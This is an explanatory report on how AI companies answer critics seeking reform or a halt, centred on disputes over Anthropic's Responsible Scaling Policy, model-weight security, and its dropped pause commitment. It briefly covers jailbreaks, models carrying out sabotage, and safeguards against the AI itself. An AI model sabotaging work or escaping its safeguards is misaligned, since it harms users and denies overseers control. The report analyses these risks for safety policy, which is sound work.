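# How frontier AI companies respond to critics who want reform and to critics who want AI development halted

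## The critics, the companies and how to tell whether a company listened

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The three that draw most of the criticism are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021 and makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are also frontier companies. Unlike the leaders of most criticized industries, some leaders in this one share much of their critics' worry. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, though their companies continued to develop AI afterward.

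Critics who share the worry disagree about the remedy. Some make reform demands, under which a company could keep developing AI but would have to do it differently, for instance by keeping to a safety policy, publishing a report or letting outsiders check its tests. Others make halt demands, under which the development of more capable AI would stop, temporarily or permanently, at one company or at all of them. Since 2023 the companies have responded with published replies, concessions, subpoenas and campaign money. They have also changed their conduct several times after criticism, though whether the criticism caused a change is usually harder to establish than the change itself.

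### The groups and their demands

Encode, an advocacy group that began as a student movement, works mainly on legislation and co-sponsored SB 53, the California AI law of 2025. The Midas Project is a small watchdog that compares what AI companies promised with what they did. METR measures what AI systems can do, sometimes with access that the companies grant it. Under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it helped develop the kind of safety policy that companies now publish. GovAI, a research centre with roots in Oxford, and SaferAI, a French nonprofit that grades companies' risk management, publish most of their criticism in papers and ratings. These five groups mostly call for reform, but some work more closely with the companies than others. METR needs a working relationship with them to test unreleased models. OpenAI later subpoenaed Encode and The Midas Project, neither of which needs such a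 relationship.

PauseAI, a volunteer network that organises petitions and protests, demands a halt. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, it asked for a pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control (PauseAI, 2024). PauseAI thought single countries could start at once, but it wanted the pause to be global because it did not expect a country or company to give up its competitive advantage for long while others carried on.

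The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superhuman AI since the early 2000s, wants a treaty. Scher (2025) drew on the institute's research in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* to propose an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research. He acknowledged that verifying compliance would be hard. StopAI wants a permanent ban, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices to press for one.

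It makes more sense to classify each demand than each group, because some groups call for both reform and a halt. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, made the best-known demand for a halt in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter, which has more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked for reforms that a company could accept while training its next model. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter*, FLI pointed to one of these, the oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, refused to sign the letter, writing in TIME that March that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but that the letter asked for too little. PauseAI, which wants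 a halt, has also campaigned for something as modest as a missing safety report.

It matters nearly as much who a demand is addressed to. FLI wrote to the labs, and any lab could have complied. PauseAI and MIRI mostly want governments to act. A company can support, oppose or ignore the idea of a treaty, but it can't make one, so the absence of a treaty is poor evidence about whether any company listened.

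### Safety frameworks and SB 53

Many reform demands concern a company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each one triggers. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework. Developers usually report the test results, along with the model's safeguards, in a document called a system card or model card.

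The May 2025 version of the RSP shows the mechanism. One of its capability thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's tests for this included trials in which some participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon using only the internet, while others also had the model. Anthropic then compared the plans. A model over the threshold needed the ASL-3 safeguards, which were stronger protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and filters to block exchanges about such weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it switched the safeguards on as a precaution.

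Critics can object to each step. The threshold may be too high, the test may be too easy, the safeguard may come late, or the company may rewrite the requirement. Research on older industries suggests that continued conflict is normal. Mena and Waeger (2014), in *Activism for corporate responsibility*, examined voluntary schemes that set standards for firms. They argued that joining one does not necessarily end a firm's conflict with activists and can lead to further pressure. In their opening example, the environmental group Friends of the Earth pressed Tesco and other firms in 2005 to join a roundtable on sustainable palm oil. Tesco joined, but four years later Friends of the Earth withdrew its support for the roundtable and dismissed it as a "smokescreen". A safety framework is looser than such a scheme because one company writes it, judges its own compliance and can amend it. Anthropic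 amended its framework in February 2026 to remove its commitment to pause.

California's SB 53 sets legal minimums for part of this. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and notify a state office of critical safety incidents. It also forbids them to retaliate against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, and lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties.

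### Kinds of response

A company under criticism can do four things that leave a public trace:

- An answer is a public reply. The company explains itself, disputes the charge or concedes a point, and goes on as before.
- A clarification is a reworded policy. The text changes, and what the company does under it stays the same.
- A change of conduct is a different action: the company publishes a report it had withheld, drops a clause from a contract, or delays a release.
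- A hostile measure imposes costs on the critic, as a subpoena does, or campaign money spent against a politician who backs the critic's bill.

A company can also stay silent. Outsiders then can't easily tell whether it ignored the critic or quietly did part of what the critic asked. Silence may also be a sound tactic. Brayden King, a sociologist of organisations at Northwestern University, told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that with so many campaigns under way, a company might do better to "wait it out" than to act on a boycott that could be out of the news within a day.

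*The sequential patterning of tactics* (den Hond, de Bakker and de Haan, 2010), a study of the campaigns against sweatshops, sorts company responses more coarsely, into two clusters: positive ones such as collaboration and compromise, and negative ones such as avoidance, defiance and manipulation. One of its cases shows why a reworded text needs its own category. Nike adopted a code of conduct for its suppliers in 1992, after several years of reports about working conditions in Indonesia. Activists saw the code as impression management, partly because Nike had not passed it on to the workers in their own languages. On the paper's reading, Nike's approach did not really change until 1998, so counting the code as a concession would date the change six years too early.

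The direction of a change matters too, because a company can respond to pressure by moving away from what the critics wanted, and a new version of a policy can tighten one commitment and loosen another.

### Whether the criticism was the cause

A change that follows criticism may have another cause. Companies revise their policies often, and AI companies have so many active critics that almost any revision will follow somebody's complaint. Internal deliberations rarely become public, so outsiders have to look for three signs of influence.

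One sign that a company listened is that it credits the critic. This is weak evidence, because a company benefits from looking responsive and may thank a friendly critic for an idea it already had. A lack of credit is almost no evidence that the company didn't listen, since a company that has just yielded to a hostile critic has good reason to keep quiet about it.

A match between the new text and the request is better evidence, as long as the request was specific. If a critic asked a company to release former employees from a particular clause and the company then does so, coincidence is unlikely. Publishing a document after a critic asked for more transparency is very weak evidence that the company listened.

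The remaining sign is that no stronger cause explains the timing. The usual alternatives are laws, incidents and competitors. Critics may have pressed a company for two years before it published its first safety framework in December 2025, but SB 53 was also due to take effect on 1 January.

Judging whether a company listened to its critics depends heavily on dates, and the Nike case shows how easily they can mislead. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?*, from Northwestern's business school, describes campus protests in the late 1990s, followed in 1999 by Nike creating a code of conduct and starting to audit its factories. Den Hond and colleagues, who built a database of about 1,100 events from 47 publications, date the first code to 1992. The students can take credit for the code only if the later date is right, though they may have influenced how Nike enforced it either way.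 Nike's change of course in 1998 also has another possible explanation, because it followed an internal study which found that the company's business model rewarded conduct contrary to the code. Activists may still have contributed to that change, since the study was partly an attempt to explain why the conflict persisted, and there would have been no conflict without their campaign.

Pressure on one company can also change what another does. Den Hond and colleagues argue that the campaign against Nike influenced Reebok, which set up a human rights department in 1988 although activists were not targeting it. Global Exchange, one of the campaigning groups, also claimed that its focus on Nike, the industry leader, led to Reebok's improvements. This kind of influence is plausible, and it would fit AI companies, which watch one another closely. But the evidence for it in 1988 is thin. By the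 paper's own timeline, field research on Nike's Indonesian suppliers only began that year, and the first newspaper and magazine articles appeared in 1992. The campaign hardly existed when Reebok acted, so critics' claims to have caused a change need to be checked as carefully as companies' denials.

### What research on corporate campaigns would lead one to expect

Sociologists and management scholars have studied activists and companies for decades, almost entirely outside AI. Their work yields three expectations, of uneven strength.

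The best-supported claim is that companies concede when they are vulnerable. King (2008) used reports in five national newspapers to study why some US boycotts of large, publicly traded corporations between 1990 and 2005 succeeded and others failed. According to a summary by his university's business school, quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, 53 of the 144 firms in the sample gave in to the boycotters' demands. Boycotts with heavy media coverage succeeded more often, and firms already struggling with their public image were more likely to concede than firms with strong reputations. Accounts of the study differ on the effect of falling sales. According to the business school's summary, earlier falls made no significant difference, but the entry for King in a bibliography of civil resistance lists declining sales among the factors that help a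 boycott.

The figure of a third probably overstates how often campaigns in general succeed, since the sample could only include boycotts that newspapers noticed. The result may also apply only partly to AI companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held through the cases of 2023 to 2025 and few of their critics organised anything like a consumer boycott. The finding about reputation should still apply. If King is right, AI companies will tend to make concessions when they already look bad for some other reason, and a precise, well-argued complaint that attracts no press will tend to achieve less than it deserves.

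The next expectation is that moderate and radical groups use different tactics and get different results, but only the claim about tactics has much support. In *Ideologically motivated activism*, Den Hond and De Bakker (2007) drew on existing theories of social movements and institutional change, without collecting new data, to argue that differences in ideology lead activist groups to choose different ways of influencing a firm. Mena and Waeger build on that argument when they describe the two types. Radical groups judge a company in absolute terms, refuse to praise it for being better than its rivals, and prefer disruptive tactics. Reformative groups, their word for moderates, judge companies against one another and value partial solutions as steps. One odd consequence is that radicals should focus on the more advanced firms, whose half-measures pass for best practice, while moderates focus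 on the laggards. In AI, groups that want a halt would then target the company with the most elaborate safety framework first.

In *Through the mud or in the boardroom*, Eesley, DeCelles and Lenox (2016) found that traditional activist groups relied on boycotts and protests, while religious groups and activist investors relied more on lawsuits and shareholder votes. Protests and boycotts were associated with more media attention, and lawsuits and shareholder votes were associated with investors' perception of risk. These findings describe the kind of pressure a company feels, and they don't establish that either sort of group wins more concessions. Even if AI companies agreed to reform demands more often, that wouldn't establish that reformers' tactics work better. Publishing a report takes a few weeks of staff time, while halting development would end a company's business, so the easier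 request would probably succeed more often whatever tactics the two sides used.

Radicals may still help moderates without winning anything themselves. Researchers call this a positive radical flank effect, in which a moderate group looks reasonable next to a more extreme one. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested it, one on animal rights with 1,116 participants and one on the climate movement with 1,656. Each participant first read about one activist group. The researchers separately varied whether the group's aims and tactics were moderate or radical. In the climate experiment, the moderate aim was to phase out fossil fuels for cars and buildings over 15 years, and the radical aim was to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Moderate tactics were peaceful marches,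 while radical tactics were damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it.

Support for the moderate group rose when the other group had used radical tactics, from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a hundred-point scale in the climate experiment. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment, but they reduced support for the group that held them. In the animal rights experiment, support for the other group fell by almost two points when its aims were radical and by about one point when its tactics were.

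That finding counts against the hope that halt demands make reform demands look moderate. PauseAI has a radical aim but mostly uses petitions and lawful protest, and the experiments found no gain in support from that combination. StopAI's blockades are closer to the condition that did raise support, though much milder than throwing stones. The experiments also tested members of the public and didn't measure what a company would concede. Participants encountered the two groups within minutes of each other, which Simpson and colleagues say may favour a contrast between them. *The Radical Flank* reports two further experiments, which used invented newspaper articles about movements that were wholly peaceful, wholly violent or mixed. A radical flank raised public support for the moderates in one experiment and lowered support for the radicals in the other.

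Simpson and colleagues expect the effect to weaken, and perhaps reverse, if a movement's opponents can persuade the public that the moderate and radical groups are really one. An AI company or its allies would then have something to gain from using one label for people who want a safety report and people who want the laboratories shut.

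## Anthropic's replies to claims that it broke its own safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was detailed enough for outsiders to check whether the company was following it, and from 2024 critics did so clause by clause. Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, where Anthropic employees sometimes reply. Most of those who replied gave their own interpretations of the policy, and these don't bind the company.

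Much of the dispute concerned AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In the first version of the RSP, a level described both a class of models and the safeguards they needed. Anthropic's models were then ASL-2. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, used the label only for safeguards. The capability thresholds that triggered those safeguards had separate names, such as CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and AI R&D-4 (the automation of AI research). Confusingly, a threshold with a 4 in its name did not always require ASL-4 safeguards.

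### Stein-Perlman's questions and requests

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on safety. In 2024 he questioned Anthropic about two gaps in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months but mentioned testing only during training and fine-tuning, so the tests could apparently lapse once a model was on sale. It also promised a policy for reporting non-compliance. Stein-Perlman wanted a way for staff and outsiders to take concerns to the board, anonymously if they wished.

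Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, told Stein-Perlman that the wording on testing was a drafting error. He said Anthropic meant the tests to continue after release and had always acted accordingly. He also said that the company had recently formalised its reporting channel, that the channel met Stein-Perlman's criteria, and that version 1.1 of the RSP would describe it. Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48.

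Stein-Perlman's next approach, *Asks for Anthropic* (2024), was broader. It listed 19 requests, most of which he had sent to Hatfield-Dodds two weeks earlier. He wanted Anthropic to let outside auditors test its models before release and to publish the agreement behind the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to hold the company to its mission. In one item, which was closer to an accusation, he wrote that Anthropic had raised the threshold for dangerous autonomy, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, without officially updating the RSP. He also asked there when the three-month testing rule applied. Stein-Perlman chose the company he rated best on safety because he thought it was the most likely to listen, whereas Mena and Waeger's account of activism would have a moderate critic target the laggards.

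Hatfield-Dodds shared the list with colleagues but declined to answer it point by point. He wrote that many of the requests were impossible to carry out, or urged a change in some direction without showing that a better trade-off existed. For example, AI safety had no established auditors or audit standards, and a company would have to decide which of dozens of applicants to admit, how to secure their access and who could publish what. He also disputed some of the facts. To explain why so few of his colleagues wrote in public, he said that he had to check every claim against confidentiality rules and often ran drafts past several people, and that he found the community around AI safety "by far the most hostile and least charitable environment" he spent time in.

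Several readers were unsatisfied. One complained of repeatedly hearing that Anthropic's conduct would look better to anyone who knew what happened internally, a claim no outsider could check. Stein-Perlman himself added a note a few days later saying publishing the list had been a poor use of everyone's attention.

The next RSP, version 2.0, came out in October 2024 and included some of what he had asked about. Anthropic also published a review of its own compliance at the time, which is still on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). In the review, Anthropic admitted four shortfalls. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had changed its autonomy tests without updating the policy, which it said the policy's ambiguous wording might have required. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one domain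 the tests weren't designed to provide the safety margin the policy specified.

The first two admissions overlap closely with the item in Stein-Perlman's list about confusing parts of the RSP. He may have prompted them, but this is unproven, since Anthropic credited nobody and could have found both problems by reviewing its own compliance. He probably would not have wanted the remedies either. Anthropic extended the interval to six months and turned the old autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing but not automatically trigger stricter safeguards.

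In March 2026 Anthropic updated its non-compliance policy, adding more ways to report and letting employees make informal inquiries. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff can report anonymously, at least one recipient must be an executive who does not answer to the official in charge of the RSP, and the board receives quarterly updates. If Anthropic confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board and may tell the public. Only staff can use the channel, although Stein-Perlman had wanted it to include outsiders.

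### Cloud providers and the meaning of "insider"

In version 2.2 of the RSP, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic committed to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" for any model that needed ASL-3 security. Those attackers included corporate espionage teams but not "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. The RSP did not define "insider". Anthropic reasoned that a weapons catastrophe would involve many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of getting around the model's safeguards) than from theft.

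In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company could not be keeping the security commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude from their data centres, so copies of the weights must be on machines there. An executive at one of these firms could order a corporate espionage team to steal them, and it is extremely difficult to stop a team with physical access to a machine from copying its memory. Habryka thought such a theft unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk in the next year at around 6%. He objected to the hosting arrangement because the RSP appeared to rule it out, not because he found it especially reckless.

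Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, created an account to reply. His comment is the closest thing to a company statement in the exchange, because he wrote as "we" about a matter within his own job. He said that Anthropic extended ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed its models and had made no exceptions for cloud providers, but he would not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton added in a short email that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

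Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee involved in revising the RSP, replied in more detail and at first gave the same reason, that the threat was out of scope. He cited a US government definition of insider threats that seemed to cover more than a company's own employees. Habryka replied that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read "insider" that way. He estimated that this reading would extend the exemption to 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers had expected 50 to 100.

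Karnofsky then explained that he had been thinking only of people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He was not sure, "even after asking around", why the RSP used broader wording. This weakened his first answer, because the attackers Anthropic had promised to resist again included data-centre staff who could reach the machines but were not authorised to handle the weights. He said he believed Anthropic was well protected against them, but that the judgement wasn't his to make and he did not know all the details.

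Anthropic's side first said that the promise did not cover these people, then said that it did and that Anthropic was keeping it. That last claim may well have been true, but the evidence was confidential, so no outsider could tell, and Habryka remained sceptical.

Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version. Habryka had suggested explicitly exempting the big cloud providers or, failing that, using a different word or defining "insider". Anthropic did none of these. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite in February 2026, dropped the list of attackers. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, which the company says include "a number of noteworthy security controls". For models at the corresponding weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry take precautions against opportunistic theft. It would be hard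 to accuse Anthropic of breaking this version on the grounds Habryka gave, but there is no public evidence that anything changed in the data centres.

### The missing definition of ASL-4

The exclusion of sophisticated insiders took effect only eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. On the day of the release, 22 May 2025, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported a different breach in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). In 2023 Anthropic had committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The detailed version of the commitment required Anthropic, before it trained an ASL-3 model, to define the capabilities that would call for ASL-4 and prepare "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was getting close to them. Lovely wrote that the current RSP did not publicly define ASL-4.

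This time a spokesperson said that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments whenever it liked, saying the board had to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. After publication, Anthropic told Lovely that the current RSP did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4, and he updated the article.

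Hubinger leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic but says on his forum profile that his comments don't represent the company. When a commenter repeated the charge, he replied more bluntly, "This is false." He wrote that the RSP did specify the ASL-4 thresholds, citing CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before release. The commenter apologised and withdrew the claim.

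The rebuttal was only partly right. Other readers pointed out that the AI R&D-4 threshold required ASL-3 security, and that AI R&D-5 was the one that required ASL-4. CBRN-4 was an ASL-4 threshold, but Anthropic said in the RSP only that it expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards and would explain them in a future update. Lovely also maintained that the promised warning sign evaluations were still missing.

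The changelog largely settles the matter. It records that in version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025, Anthropic "decided not to maintain" the commitment to define tests for the next level in advance. Anthropic said the commitment was needlessly complex because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic therefore did not break the policy in force when it released Claude Opus 4, because it had withdrawn the promise 52 days earlier. A reader of the Obsolete article also raised the technicality that the promise might not have been triggered anyway, since the safeguards were only precautionary.

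Lovely's complaint that Anthropic made the change quietly is better supported. The summary of version 2.1 on Anthropic's updates page mentions the new promise but not the one it replaced. Readers had to open the policy document or a marked-up copy to learn that the earlier promise was gone. The spokesperson had also pointed Lovely to October 2024, but the changelog dates the withdrawal to March 2025.

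Anthropic never published the update that was to explain ASL-4. The version after 2.2 was the rewrite, in which Anthropic stopped defining safety levels for future models. It now uses the term only for safeguards already in place, and says a list of controls for more capable models would be "overly rigid".

### The Mythos risk discussion

The rewrite replaced some fixed requirements with duties to report. Anthropic would publish a Risk Report on the dangers of its models every three to six months. Between reports, it would have to publish a further discussion if it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than any in the latest report. It would also have to publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in use inside the company posed "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

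Claude Mythos Preview was an early test of both rules. Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026, the day the new RSP took effect. It announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, and published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) with the announcement. By then some outside partners had been using the model for several weeks.

*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, argued that giving early access to partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, had probably triggered the duty to publish. In its system card for Mythos, Anthropic had quoted the public-deployment rule when explaining its reporting duties, which suggests that it thought the rule applied to the April release. That release was also restricted to selected organisations, so the post argued that if it was a public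 deployment, the partners' earlier access was too.

A commenter thought "public deployment" more naturally meant access for the general public, and suggested that the passage in the system card might be left over from an earlier draft. The system card partly supports him, because Anthropic states there that it decided not to make the model generally available. But on that reading, the RSP had no rule for a powerful model available only to a few dozen outside companies.

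The post's author was less sure whether Anthropic had broken the 30-day rule. The risk update had concluded that the overall risk from misalignment was "very low, but higher than for previous models", and it was unclear whether that counted as significant. The 30 days also began only when Anthropic "determined" that a model qualified, and the RSP set no deadline for determining this. The post included an analysis by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 that made a stronger case for a violation than the author accepted.

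By late May 2026 nobody from Anthropic had replied beneath the post, and no reply elsewhere is known. The company did respond quickly to another critic of the same release, who objected that a sentence in the risk update was too optimistic about controlling future dangers. Someone at Anthropic explained that the sentence referred only to the alignment failures found in Mythos, and the company corrected the wording on 10 April, three days after publication.

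Later versions of the RSP improve the disputed rules but do not settle whether Anthropic broke them. Version 3.1, of 2 April, compared internal models with those covered by a prior Risk Report instead of with Anthropic's public models. This change came too late to affect a 30-day period that began in February. In the changelog for version 3.3, of 26 May, Anthropic said only that it had refined its approach to updates between reports. By version 3.4, in July, an internal model triggered the duty if it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of every model whose risks Anthropic had publicly analysed.

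That wording resolves one of the post's complaints, because "significantly" now clearly describes the increase in risk over earlier models. It also removes a confusing footnote about which risks counted. The post's two most practical complaints still stand, because version 3.4 does not define "publicly deploy" and the 30 days still run from a determination that Anthropic can make when it chooses.

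Other changes affected the Risk Reports. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a report and gave it a say over who conducts one. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public text. It also reduced who is guaranteed access to the unredacted report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, and let a report describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Readers had also asked whether the Risk Report published with version 3.0 should have covered Mythos. Under the new rule, Anthropic could leave out a model that it began using on the day a report appeared.

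### Whether detailed replies are cheap

A sceptic could say that an Anthropic employee writes a few paragraphs, the critic thanks him, and the company trains and sells its models as before. The public evidence mostly supports this view. It doesn't show that Anthropic delayed a release, moved its weights or added a technical safeguard because of any of these charges. The clearest match between a request and an action is the bug bounty programme (payments for finding flaws in its models), which Stein-Perlman asked for and later marked as done, but Anthropic had already promised it more than a year earlier.

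But unchanged conduct counts against a company only if the critic was right. If Anthropic really did keep testing its models after release, as Hatfield-Dodds said, Stein-Perlman's question called only for clearer wording. The commenter whom Hubinger corrected also had the facts wrong. The objection is stronger where Anthropic's reply did not refute the charge, as with Habryka's about cloud providers. Anthropic removed the clause he had cited without providing the protection he had read into it or admitting that the protection was missing.

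The replies had drawbacks for the people who wrote them. Karnofsky's explanations gave Habryka a better argument than the one he started with, and a company that only wanted to look responsive would have stopped after Clinton's first comment. The replies were also useful to outsiders, who learned that Anthropic employees did not agree with the obvious reading of the company's security clause.

Karnofsky told Habryka that the exchange was part of a general change in his thinking, and that so much specific detail in the RSP was unlikely to be a good idea. This is more troubling for critics, because if detailed criticism persuades a company to write fewer details, later critics will have less to hold it to. Criticism was probably not the main reason for the rewrite, which also dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause. Anthropic justified the rewrite mainly by the danger of restraining itself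 while competitors carried on. Still, critics had drawn most of their material from Anthropic's precise promises, and the rewrite left fewer of those.

An outside judgment would be more useful than another reply from Anthropic. Version 3.4 of the RSP requires Anthropic to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Such a review could decide whether Anthropic missed the deadline for the Mythos discussion, but the RSP does not commit Anthropic to publishing the result.

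## Anthropic drops its commitment to pause, and answers its critics

From September 2023, Anthropic publicly promised to stop training and releasing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. It withdrew that promise in version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Critics of the earlier versions had mostly wanted Anthropic to keep its promises or define them better, and the push to loosen them came from inside the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had argued for it since February 2025. On the day of the release, he defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a LessWrong post in which he spoke for himself, not the company. Oliver Habryka and other critics replied in the comments, and Karnofsky answered some of them.

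### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment" that Anthropic would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". If its safeguards fell behind its models, Anthropic would have to wait before training or deploying them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no such sentence. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

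Both sets of measures depend on four capability thresholds. SL4 in the table is the second-highest level on a scale from RAND, a US research organisation, that rates how well a company protects its model weights from theft.

| What the AI could do | What Anthropic plans on its own | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
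| Help expert-backed teams make new weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near SL4 |
| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
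| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Security research, logging of all critical development work, alignment tests and externally reviewed reports | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the AI itself |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations at the first and third thresholds. At the last threshold, it says it cannot guarantee on its own that such advanced AI would be safe.

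Anthropic weakened its promises about future safeguards, but it did not weaken any safeguard already in place, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on GovAI's blog. It also promised to adopt stronger safeguards if other companies did or if it had a clear lead, and to try to match a competitor's more effective safeguard if the cost was comparable.

Two new kinds of document partly replace the dropped commitment. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable. The company says these are not "hard commitments", but it will publicly grade its progress towards them. In the Risk Reports, Anthropic has to explain how dangerous its models are and why it went ahead with them. If it proceeded with a high-risk model, Karnofsky writes, it would have to discuss how its safeguards compared with its competitors' and what it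 had done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any report that justifies a decision partly by marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose.

### The escape clause

The old promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the earlier versions. In version 1, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as "a clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help to prevent it. In version 2, Anthropic made the exception much wider, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. In that case, it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

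Karnofsky helped METR develop these policies in 2023, and METR's introductory post already included the idea of such a clause. It suggested that a company could keep scaling if the risk from its rivals was unacceptably high and it had tried everything else. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks the passage was overconfident in assuming that tests would reveal a clear line between safe and dangerous models.

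Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic's commitments were all conditional in principle, which supports Karnofsky's view that the company never promised to pause regardless of what others did. But version 3.0 is still a large change. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if a rival behaved badly. It now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals strengthen theirs, or if it is clearly ahead of them.

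Karnofsky says it would not obviously have been wrong for Anthropic to keep the clause and invoke it when needed, but he gives two reasons against doing so. Staff would have had two incompatible plans, the Roadmap and the old list of requirements, and Anthropic would have had to tell them to ignore one. He also doubts that invoking the clause would have alarmed anybody, and thinks other developers might instead have learned that a company can drop its safety commitments once they become inconvenient.

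### Whether a lone pause would help

Anthropic's main reason for the change, given in the policy itself, is a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

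In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic said it had expected that when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the evidence would help persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are usually out by the time such a study ends. Anthropic added that the political climate had turned against regulation.

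Karnofsky thinks this ambiguity undermines the case for a commitment to pause. More than nine months after Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The old policy would have required a pause when the company could no longer convince people that the risk was low but could not yet convince them that it was high. He thinks a company that paused then would "look deluded and over-alarmist" and that its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit.

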